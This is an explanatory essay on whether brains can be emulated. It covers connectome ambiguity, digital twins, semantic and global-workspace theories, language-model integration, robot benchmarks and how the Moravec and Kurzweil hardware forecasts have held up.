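A connectome shows that one neuron has a synapse on another. The synapse's strength depends on how much neurotransmitter the sending neuron releases and which receptors the receiving neuron has. The receiving neuron's response then depends on its ion channels. Electron microscope images show little of this, although they do show a synapse's size, and larger synapses tend to be stronger.

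Recordings can supply some of the missing values, but often not all of them. Take a neuron, C, that receives input from two others, A and B, and suppose its firing rate is a simple weighted sum:

rate of C = (strength of A's synapse × rate of A) + (strength of B's synapse × rate of B)

If A and B always fire together at 10 spikes per second, and C also fires at 10, the strengths of their connections to C must add up to 1. They could be 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 2 and −1, in which case B inhibits C. A longer recording of the same behaviour won't help, since every pair that adds up to 1 fits it perfectly. But if an experimenter silences A, the pairs predict different results. C should slow to 5 spikes per second if the strengths are 0.5 and 0.5, slow to 1 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, and stop firing if they are 2 and −1. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings in which experimenters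 also disturb the network.

The number of solutions grows quickly in more realistic models. When Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated their three-cell circuit in 2004, they kept the wiring the same and combined 150 sets of cell properties with 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths, making 20.25 million networks. About 2% produced a rhythm that met all the criteria taken from real animals, so the recordings ruled out most of the networks but left more than 400,000.

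More recent theoretical work suggests that a modeller may not need to record every neuron. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks, in which a "teacher" stood in for a brain and a "student" had the same wiring but started with different neuron properties. When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with different internal activity, so the connectome and behaviour together were not enough to recover the teacher's neural activity. When they also trained the student to match the recorded activity of a small group of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match as well.

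A wiring map can make up for a lot of missing recordings. With the wiring known, the number of neurons that had to be recorded depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, and much less on the network's size. If the activity of 100,000 neurons is a mixture of 50 patterns, a few hundred well-chosen neurons might be enough. Without the wiring, a model can match the recorded neurons while its other neurons do almost anything.

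This result may not apply to brains, for two reasons. The student had an accurate wiring diagram and the right kind of equations, whereas real maps contain errors and omit the neuropeptide signals that pass between unconnected neurons. The result also covers only the activity that the recordings sample. A person reading in a scanner does not produce the patterns of activity seen during a fight or a fever, and those patterns may depend on values that can't be determined from recordings made during reading.

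### Why there is still no digital worm

John White and colleagues published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, but no model of the worm is yet generally accepted as an emulation. Schons describes sceptics who doubt that anyone can copy a larger brain when forty years have not been enough to copy the worm's.

No one has yet copied the worm's brain, although hardware fast enough to run it has existed for years. Even with the most demanding neuron model that Carlsmith considered, 300 neurons would need only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 3% of what a single V100 graphics processor can do. The worm is therefore an unusually clear case of a brain whose emulation is held up by something other than computing power.

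Nearly everything except the wiring was missing, and White and colleagues had assembled even the wiring map from sections of five different worms. The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions. To record from a worm's neurons with electrodes, an experimenter has to cut through its tough outer layer and hold it still, and can then reach only one or a few cells. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. They filmed the whole brain later still, and a moving worm bends so much that it was hard to tell which glowing dot was which neuron. A set of colour labels called NeuroPAL largely solved that problem in 2021.

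The worm's neurons are also hard to model. Most of them seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so standard spiking models fit them poorly. A modeller also needs to know each cell's ion channels, but researchers have recorded only a small subset of these channels. OpenWorm filled the gaps with values from related channels in other species.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, across all species. Nemaload, an attempt to use the new light-based tools on the worm, lasted only from 2011 to 2013.

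This history supports the copying claim well, because plentiful computing power did not make up for the missing data. It is weaker evidence that a copy is impossible, since for most of the forty years nobody could collect the data. That excuse will not hold much longer, because the tools for recording, labelling and stimulating worm neurons now exist. If a well-funded team used them on every neuron and still could not predict what a worm does, the sceptics would have a far stronger case.

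### Starting with small brains

Optimists expect that test soon, though perhaps in other animals. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists estimate fully emulating the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly could take three to eight years. One of its investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' survey.

Mapping a whole mammalian brain mostly takes money and equipment, because researchers can slice, stain and photograph a preserved brain for years. Recording the activity of a whole one may never be possible, because it has to be done in a living brain, without harming it, in the time its owner can spare. To model larger brains, Arkhipov and his colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where they can measure both. With enough matched data, a program might predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections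 and molecules. They could then apply the program to a map of a mouse or human brain in which most neurons had never been recorded.

The matched zebrafish data is well suited to testing whether a brain's structure predicts its function, and a standard benchmark already exists. The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, released in 2025, measures how well models forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons from their recent activity. If models that use the wiring forecast much better than models that ignore it, that would be direct evidence that it does.

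The biggest uncertainty in the plan is whether a rule inferred from fish would hold in people. A week-old larva has had little time to learn, but most differences between human brains presumably come from learning. Nobody could check the rule thoroughly in a person either, because that would require the recordings the rule is meant to replace.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, tests part of the process in its Brain Emulation Challenge. It generates artificial brains in which it knows every value, along with the data that a laboratory would obtain from them. Researchers try to reconstruct the brain from the data and then see exactly where they went wrong, which is impossible with real tissue. But an artificial brain contains only the mechanisms that its makers thought to include, so a method could pass the test and still fail on a real brain that uses others.

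### Models fitted to brain activity

Other researchers leave out the wiring and train a model directly on recordings, producing what is often called a digital twin. One of the most detailed covers part of a mouse's visual cortex. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an artificial neural network that a team at Stanford and elsewhere trained to predict how the mouse's neurons respond to images. According to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, 900 minutes of recordings were enough for it to predict the responses of tens of thousands of neurons to new images. It could also predict a neuron's type and location, so a model fitted to activity can recover some facts about anatomy. It is still a simulation rather than an emulation, because it does not copy the cortex's wiring.

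Digital twins of human brains have to rely on much coarser data. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on models of 6,986 people, each with 90 brain regions. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so each region represents hundreds of millions of them. The researchers adjusted each model until it reproduced that person's functional MRI scan. In a test on 2,018 people, the personal models matched the scans 12% better on average than models fitted to a group, and only 19 people showed no improvement.

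As a check, they compared each region's excitability in the models with its grey matter volume, which they had not used in the fitting. The average correlation was 0.266. Squaring it gives about 0.07, so differences in volume account for about 7% of the variation in excitability. The models therefore reflect something real about each brain, but as with the Digital Twin Brain, a good fit does not identify the mechanism.

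Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2026 review that a true digital twin must represent one living person and keep changing as new measurements come in. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* explains that electron microscopy needs dead tissue, so nobody can repeatedly map a living person's synapses. A twin updated during someone's life therefore has to be coarser than a detailed emulation, which could only capture the brain at death. Zhang's team expects twins to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about cell types and whole-brain scans of the individual.

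Stanford University is planning the most ambitious attempt so far. It intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. By Zhang's definition, the result would be closer to a general model of the human brain than to a twin, because it will be trained on data from many people at once.

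Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to record brain activity with two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine will measure blood oxygen at a resolution of about a millimetre. Wearable magnetic sensors will track activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it less precisely. In the first round, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, so the model will have to learn how recordings made at different times fit together.

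A cube of brain tissue one millimetre wide contains about 70,000 neurons on average, so each MRI signal blends the activity of tens of thousands of cells. The project's "super-resolution hypothesis" is that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour may still represent brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, comparable to recordings from inside the skull. One reason for doubt is that many combinations of cells can produce the same average, as in the example of neurons A and B. But brain activity has regularities, and a model that learned them could rule out many of those combinations.

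The planned checks include new tasks, other laboratories' data and comparisons with simpler models. Most of them will show only how well the model predicts further scans. To test the hypothesis itself, the team would have to compare the model's predictions with electrode recordings from inside human brains. Hospitals already collect such recordings from some patients with epilepsy.

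## Combining knowledge across domains, and what AI achieves without a living body

Most of the detailed maps and models of mammalian brains cover a single region. According to the critic's fourth premise, good copies of separate regions would not produce human thought, because people think by combining different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a guest reaches for a dish just out of the oven. The host sees steam, knows that hot china burns, judges where the guest's hand is heading, and says "careful" in a tone that won't embarrass anyone. The host has combined perceptual, motor, social and verbal knowledge within about a second.

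A set of separate modules could each match a person in its own domain, run at any speed, and still fail to warn the guest. A vision module might detect the steam and a language module might have the right words, but the warning comes only if the vision module's output can change what the language module does. Linking modules one pair at a time soon becomes unmanageable. Ten modules form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own translator. If every module can read and write one shared format, ten translators are enough.

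### A hub for concepts

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has such a format. In the nineteenth century, Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert thought it didn't need one. They proposed that the brain keeps the taste of an apple near its areas for taste, the look of it near its areas for vision, and so on, and connects them all. In their account, tasting an apple brings back everything else the person knows about apples.

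Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, argues that these connections are not enough and defends the hub-and-spoke model. In this model, the specialised areas are the spokes, and a further region, the hub, combines their information into a representation that belongs to no single sense. The hub is in the anterior temporal lobes, at the front of the brain's lower sides. *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components* gives the example of a steering wheel. One spoke supplies its round shape, another its turning movement and another its place inside a car, and the hub combines them into one concept.

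His reason is that features are a poor guide to meaning when taken one at a time. Coffee pots can be glass, porcelain or copper, and a teapot that has lost its lid is still a teapot. Some categories cannot be recognised by adding up features at all. Take two socks, which match if both are black or both are white. Let x and y be 1 for a black sock and 0 for a white one, and suppose a network reports a match whenever a × x + b × y is at least some threshold t. To get every case right, it needs:

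- both white: 0 ≥ t
- both black: a + b ≥ t
- one of each: a < t and b < t

The last line implies that a + b is less than 2t. Since t is zero or negative, 2t is no greater than t, so a + b must be less than t. This contradicts the second line, so no choice of weights works. Adding an intermediate layer with one unit for "both black" and another for "both white" solves the problem.

This shows that a network needs intermediate units, but they could be scattered across the brain. The evidence that many of them are close together comes mainly from semantic dementia, a disease in which the anterior temporal lobes waste away. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who probably had it. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* recounts that the patients lost specific knowledge of words and objects before general knowledge, while their memory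 for events was preserved.

Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, collected drawings by 19 patients who had heard only the name of each thing. One patient's duck had a beak and two legs at first, but four legs a year later. Another patient, whom they cite from an earlier study, saw the same picture of an elephant four times over 18 months and called it "elephant", "horse", "horse" and "animal". The tasks run in opposite directions, from word to picture and from picture to word, yet knowledge fades in the same order in both. A fault in vision or speech alone would not cause this. People with word deafness, for example, cannot understand a spoken word but understand it when they read it.

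Experiments on healthy people support the same conclusion. Lambon Ralph describes one in which researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt small areas of the brain. Pulses over the anterior temporal lobe made people slower to name animals and man-made objects, by the same amount. Pulses over a parietal area involved in handling things made them slower to name only the objects that people manipulate. So the hub and the spokes both seem to contribute.

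Researchers still dispute where the hub is and even whether it exists. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* notes that some researchers place it further back, in the fusiform gyrus, while others think a distributed system or language could do the same job. The disease also spreads beyond the anterior temporal lobes, so it is hard to say which region's loss causes the symptoms.

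For someone copying a whole brain, the dispute hardly matters. An accurate emulation would include the hub, wherever it is, along with everything else.

### The global workspace

Semantic memory holds a concept together, but the host also has to apply several concepts to one problem. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an account of how people do this. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version based on neurons, which they set out again in a recent commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In their account, the brain is full of specialised processors that work in parallel without the person being aware of them. A small part of their output enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. Once information about the steam enters the host's workspace, the circuits for speech, movement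 and planning can all use it.

They give two signs that this happens. First, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus crosses the threshold for being consciously seen, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely, rather than just growing in proportion to the stimulus. They call this ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only a brief local response. Second, the workspace holds very little at once, which is why people counting basketball passes can miss someone in a gorilla suit.

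Dehaene and Naccache think the broadcast depends on neurons with long axons that connect distant parts of the cortex. A map of one cubic millimetre cuts through nearly all of these axons, so any copy assembled from small samples will lack the integration, however good each sample is. The fourth premise therefore adds some support to the copying claim. Other theories explain conscious access differently, and none is generally accepted.

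### Landauer's estimate of human memory

How much knowledge does a person have to combine? Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, put it at around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Thomas Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research and avoided counting synapses altogether. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material showed how much they had retained. Dividing this by the study time gave about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to:

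(2 bits per second) × (1.5 × 10⁹ seconds) = 3 × 10⁹ bits

Forgetting brings the total down somewhat.

To turn a test score into bits, Landauer imagined that the brain gives each picture a random code b bits long. A person makes mistakes when a new picture happens to have the same code as an old one. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed adults 2,500 pictures, then asked them to pick the familiar picture from pairs in which the other was new. They got 93% right. The chance that a new picture's code matches one of the 2,500 is roughly 2,500 ÷ 2ᵇ, and in those cases the person guesses and is wrong half the time:

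½ × (2,500 ÷ 2ᵇ) = 0.07, so 2ᵇ ≈ 18,000 and b ≈ 14

*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* gives the published figure as 13.8 bits per picture.

The method measures only the information needed for the test. Someone who also remembers which way a cup's handle was pointing has stored more than 14 bits, but this test would not detect the extra information. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure motor skills such as riding a bicycle, and considers the total accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. Landauer's estimate also drew a detailed published critique, and he replied to it. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, later estimated linguistic knowledge separately at 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of this is word meaning, estimated by multiplying 40,000 words by 300 dimensions of meaning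 at one bit each. This is a very rough measure of what someone knows about a word such as "marriage".

Even if Landauer's estimate was 100 times too low, the information would fit on a phone, so storage capacity is clearly not the problem for a machine that only has to do what people do. The description of a human brain's synapses discussed earlier takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, 17 million times his figure. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them. Someone copying a brain can't store only the smaller amount, because nobody knows which details of the synapses carry the memories.

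### Cyc and integration by hand

Organising the knowledge is much harder. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense. His team wrote everyday facts and rules in formal logic, and a program drew conclusions from them. Because the rules shared a format, the program could combine a rule about liquids with a rule about carpets. By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million concepts and 24.5 million rules and assertions, most of them written by hand.

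Combining facts produced mistakes that nobody had foreseen. In an early example, Cyc contained the rule that people have no electrical parts. Given a story about a man, Fred, shaving with an electric razor, the program treated Fred and the razor as one object and generated a question about whether he was still a person while shaving. Lenat's team later split the knowledge into contexts called microtheories. Statements have to be consistent within a context but can contradict those in other contexts, so vampires can exist in fiction without existing in medicine. A program then needs common sense to work out which contexts apply.

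Companies found uses for Cyc in specialised jobs. Lenat had hoped it would learn most of what it lacked by reading, but it never became able to do so, even though computers became thousands of times faster during the project. Cyc is therefore good evidence that faster computers do not produce integrated knowledge, at least when people have to write the links.

### Integration by training

A language model learns the links between pieces of knowledge during training, rather than having people write them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers that each revise them. The last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does.

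Training a language model on recipes, medical textbooks and novels adjusts the same set of weights. If the model represented heat one way for cooking and another way for burns, each representation would improve only with its own kind of text. A single representation that worked for both would improve with either, so training tends to favour it. Developers can add pictures by cutting them into patches and converting each patch into a vector of the same length as those for words. To predict the caption under a photograph of a steaming dish, the model then has to process the picture in much the same way as the phrase "a steaming dish".

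Training on text can even produce a representation of space. Dehaene and Naccache mention a small language model that Adam Karvonen trained in 2024 on chess games written as lists of moves. The training data included no picture of a board, but Karvonen could read the positions of the pieces on an eight-by-eight grid from the model's internal activity.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported something like a global workspace inside one of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model could put into words if asked. They took the vector h at a given layer and calculated how a small change in it affects the vector at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They then averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

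J = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in h)

Multiplying h by J and then by the model's ordinary output weights gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the current state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one text.

The method picks out concepts that don't appear in the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the method ranked "orange" first. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

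They also changed these states to see the effect. They asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the vector for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". In tests across many categories, they split each concept's representation into the part their method picks out and the rest. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, even though the first part accounts for only 6% or 7% of the representation's variance.

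Another experiment relates most closely to the critic's claim. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. This one change affected its answers on several subjects. It named the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But it kept writing in Spanish, because routine word prediction does not use the workspace. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently but did much worse at tasks that required several steps of reasoning.

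The results call for caution because Anthropic was studying its own product, and the method misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team during the work, and a positive result supports their own theory. They nevertheless list several differences between the model and a brain. Activity passes through the model's layers once for each token instead of circulating, although each new token feeds into the next pass. The evidence for ignition is incomplete. A conversation also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model has no lasting memory of it.

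The lack of lasting memory is probably the most important of these limitations for work. A person who learns on Monday that a client hates phone calls will use that on Friday while planning something else. A language model can do so only if someone adds a way to save the fact and return it to the model's input. Still, Anthropic's researchers found the workspace in the trained model without anyone having built it in, which counts heavily against the idea that integration requires a body or a design copied from the brain.

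### Concepts without senses

A model's concepts could be well connected and still differ from a person's. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by having language models give the same ratings that people had given to about 4,442 words in two large surveys. In one survey, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through each sense and through actions with each part of the body.

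The models matched people best on qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on sensory qualities, and hardly at all on those related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities. An embodied view of concepts predicts this pattern, and the effect of images suggests that it is at least partly due to the kind of training data.

The gap's effect on ability is less clear. A model that inaccurately rates how much pasta involves the mouth may still give excellent instructions for cooking it. The gap can also shrink without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes an experiment in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. Either the model already had some relevant knowledge but was not using it, or it learned what ratings people tend to give. Ciaccio and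 Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that people, too, learn some concepts from language alone.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models*, by Ellie Pavlick (2023), treats whether a model of the mind needs grounding as an empirical question. Philosophers still disagree about how much human meaning depends on the senses, so she argues that a lack of grounding should not by itself disqualify a language model as a model of the mind. The better test is whether the model fails where grounding ought to matter.

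### What systems do through a screen

One such test puts a system somewhere unfamiliar to see whether it can learn from its own actions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the environments. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people, so it is not simply the percentage of games won.

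When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one is the same for every company's models. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs, the model scored 99.9%. Playing these games is a closed loop of perception and action, although the environments are simple and wait for the player to move.

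OSWorld and its successor, OSWorld 2.0, measure whether a system can use ordinary desktop software by viewing the screen and operating a mouse and keyboard. A task might involve finding figures in an email and entering them in a spreadsheet. When Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced the original set of 369 tasks in 2024, people completed about 72% of them and the best model about 12%. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 75% for its GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. These tasks combine vision, language and planning, and much paid work also uses desktop software.

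### Moravec's paradox and household robots

Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, because animals have been refining their ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

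Image recognition has improved so much since then that the paradox now applies mainly to movement. The leading attempt to solve it is the vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots. The resulting model takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs a series of movements for the robot's arms.

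*DAM-VLA* (2026) reports that, in the developers' own tests, a robot successfully picked up and placed objects in 91.4% of trials in familiar conditions, and in 82.2% with new objects, new backgrounds and distracting items. But the robot had trained on this task, which is one of the simplest things a hand can do.

*LM-X* (2026) tested models on a wider set of tasks, including folding cloth, arranging tableware and inserting a battery, using four types of robot. Each model first trained on demonstrations of every task. The developers' own model, LM-X, succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 50.7% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Developers have more reason to get the best out of their own model than out of a competitor's, so the true differences may be smaller.

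Results are much worse when the task itself is new. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 24% of attempts at tasks it had not trained on. Its results varied widely even on tasks it had trained on. It took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87% of the time, but always failed to put cups on a holder. The tasks appear to come from a simulated set called RLBench, and such tasks are harder in real kitchens.

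| System | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DAM-VLA | Picking and placing, familiar conditions | 91.4% |
| DAM-VLA | Picking and placing, new objects and backgrounds | 82.2% |
| LM-X | Seven household and factory tasks, after training on each | 73.5% |
| π0.5 | The same seven tasks, after the same training | 36.4% |
| π0.5 | Tasks it had not trained on, probably simulated | 24% |

Independent testing of robots has barely begun. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators in different places compared seven general-purpose systems in pairs, in more than 600 trials on real robots. The trials ranked the systems against one another but did not establish whether any of them performs well. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes low-cost, standardised equipment that other laboratories can copy, and reports tests of seven models on it. One of these, ACT, is an older method that learns movements from demonstrations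 without a language model. It succeeded in 9 of 50 trials (18%) in familiar conditions and 3 of 40 (7.5%) in unfamiliar ones, though with so few trials some of the difference could be chance.

The embodiment argument therefore still mostly holds for physical work. A plumber or a nurse has to handle unfamiliar objects all day, and 24% would not be good enough. The cause may simply be a shortage of data, though, since the internet holds trillions of words but very few records of how hard a hand was gripping when a cup began to slip. If so, robots lack experience with a body, which engineers can provide without making the body alive or copying anyone's brain. However, more hours of demonstrations may still not be enough, since a person can often use an unfamiliar kitchen after watching someone else use it once.

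### Borrowed embodiment

People who think that cognition depends on the body can still explain the successes of language models, because the models train on text written by people with bodies. Someone had to see a glass shatter before anyone could write that glasses shatter. On this view, the models rely on what people learned through their bodies, and their success shows how much of that knowledge language can convey.

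The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, known for the symbol grounding problem, makes a similar argument in *Language writ large* (2025), written as a dialogue with ChatGPT. The problem is that a dictionary defines every word with other words, so someone who knew none of them could look words up for ever without learning what any of them refers to. People avoid this because they have connected some words directly to things they can see and handle, and can learn the rest from definitions. Harnad says language models completely lack these connections. He suggests they do so well because human language, in very large amounts, has constraints of its own that make their output coherent.

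The reply is right about where the knowledge came from. It also explains the pattern of failures, because models do worst at what people rarely write down. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a machine needs a body to think. Most people learned most of what they know from others, and they can still use that knowledge to reason, plan and do their jobs. Few geographers have visited every country they can describe, and blind people learn some of what they know about colour from sighted people.

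If language models could only repeat what embodied people had already worked out, they should fail wherever nobody has written anything down. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing this, because a system has to discover the rules of new environments by acting in them. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to explain by borrowing alone, although its general skill at exploring a game may well come from human examples. The robot results fit the borrowing explanation better. One of the unfamiliar tasks π0.5 failed was putting an umbrella in an umbrella stand, and although many people have written about umbrella stands, hardly anyone has explained how far to tilt the umbrella.

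## What follows for forecasts based on hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected machines to master tasks like the umbrella stand last. He compares human abilities to a landscape that water is slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He thought machines would master even the abilities on the peaks within another half century, by about 2048. His better-known date, the 2020s, was only for when the hardware would become affordable.

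### How Moravec and Kurzweil reached their dates

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer at chess, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because he had no separate evidence for a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth.

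Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 18 doublings. That would happen around 2016 at one doubling per year, or around 2025 at one every 18 months. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030, which left some room for growth to slow.

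Moravec expected software to keep pace with hardware. He blamed AI's slow progress on researchers' computers, which had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because cheaper hardware was used to equip more researchers rather than to give each one more power. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many researchers had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, which faster computers might not help with. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but said that under current circumstances computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

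Moravec sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20. If their funders kept only ten of them and spent the savings on hardware, those ten would have enough computing power in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, so even his model required trial and error as well as hardware.

Kurzweil used a different estimate of the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calculated:

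(10¹¹ neurons) × (1,000 connections each) × (200 calculations per second) = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023 in one passage and around 2020 in another. He was not worried about errors in the estimate, because at his growth rates even several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years. In the exchange with Hanson, Sandberg offered an estimate 100 times Moravec's. That difference adds less than seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, but nearly 17 if it doubles only every two and a half years, so an undercount of the brain's computing matters more when hardware improves slowly.

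Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In his 2005 book, as reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reasoned that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year, with models of the brain close behind. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that the singularity would follow around 2045. AI Impacts points out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the hardware trend, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

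Kurzweil also gave dates for copying the brain. A list in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives 2025 as the year computers simulate the entire human brain. In the same interview, he called it conservative to expect a very accurate, detailed simulation of every brain region by the late 2020s.

### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's price forecast was good. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found that computing cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, when his curve implied about $1. Ten years later, Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. This comparison makes his forecast look somewhat better than it was, because a graphics card needs a computer around it and reaches its full speed only on highly parallel work, while MIPS measured general-purpose computing.

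Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too early. At 32-bit precision, the same card falls short of his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by a factor of 200. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision, which is still only a sixth of his figure.

Almost anyone can now rent the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated. One H100 can perform that many at 16-bit precision, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts the rent at about $2 an hour. AI's remaining shortcomings are therefore unlikely to come from a lack of processor speed, which is what these forecasts measured.

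Kurzweil's Turing test date has held up better than his hardware date. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona. Kurzweil's formal bet on 2029 involves a much harder test, with hours of interviews with each judge. Machines have not yet mastered all the abilities Moravec expected them to master last, since robots still fail most tasks they have not trained on, but he allowed until about 2048 for those.

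However, developers created the software by training models on human text rather than by Kurzweil's route of reverse-engineering a brain. An appendix to the memo lists 20 major innovations in AI and classifies only two as strongly influenced by neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks that process images. The classification is rough, but none of the innovations required copying a brain.

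The predictions about copying the brain failed badly. Nobody had an accurate simulation of a human brain in 2025, and no laboratory is close. According to Scientific American, Markram had promised such a simulation even sooner, within ten years of a 2009 lecture.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly reached, on graphics cards |
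| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 | Missed by a factor of 6 to 200 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short conversations |
| Markram: a simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
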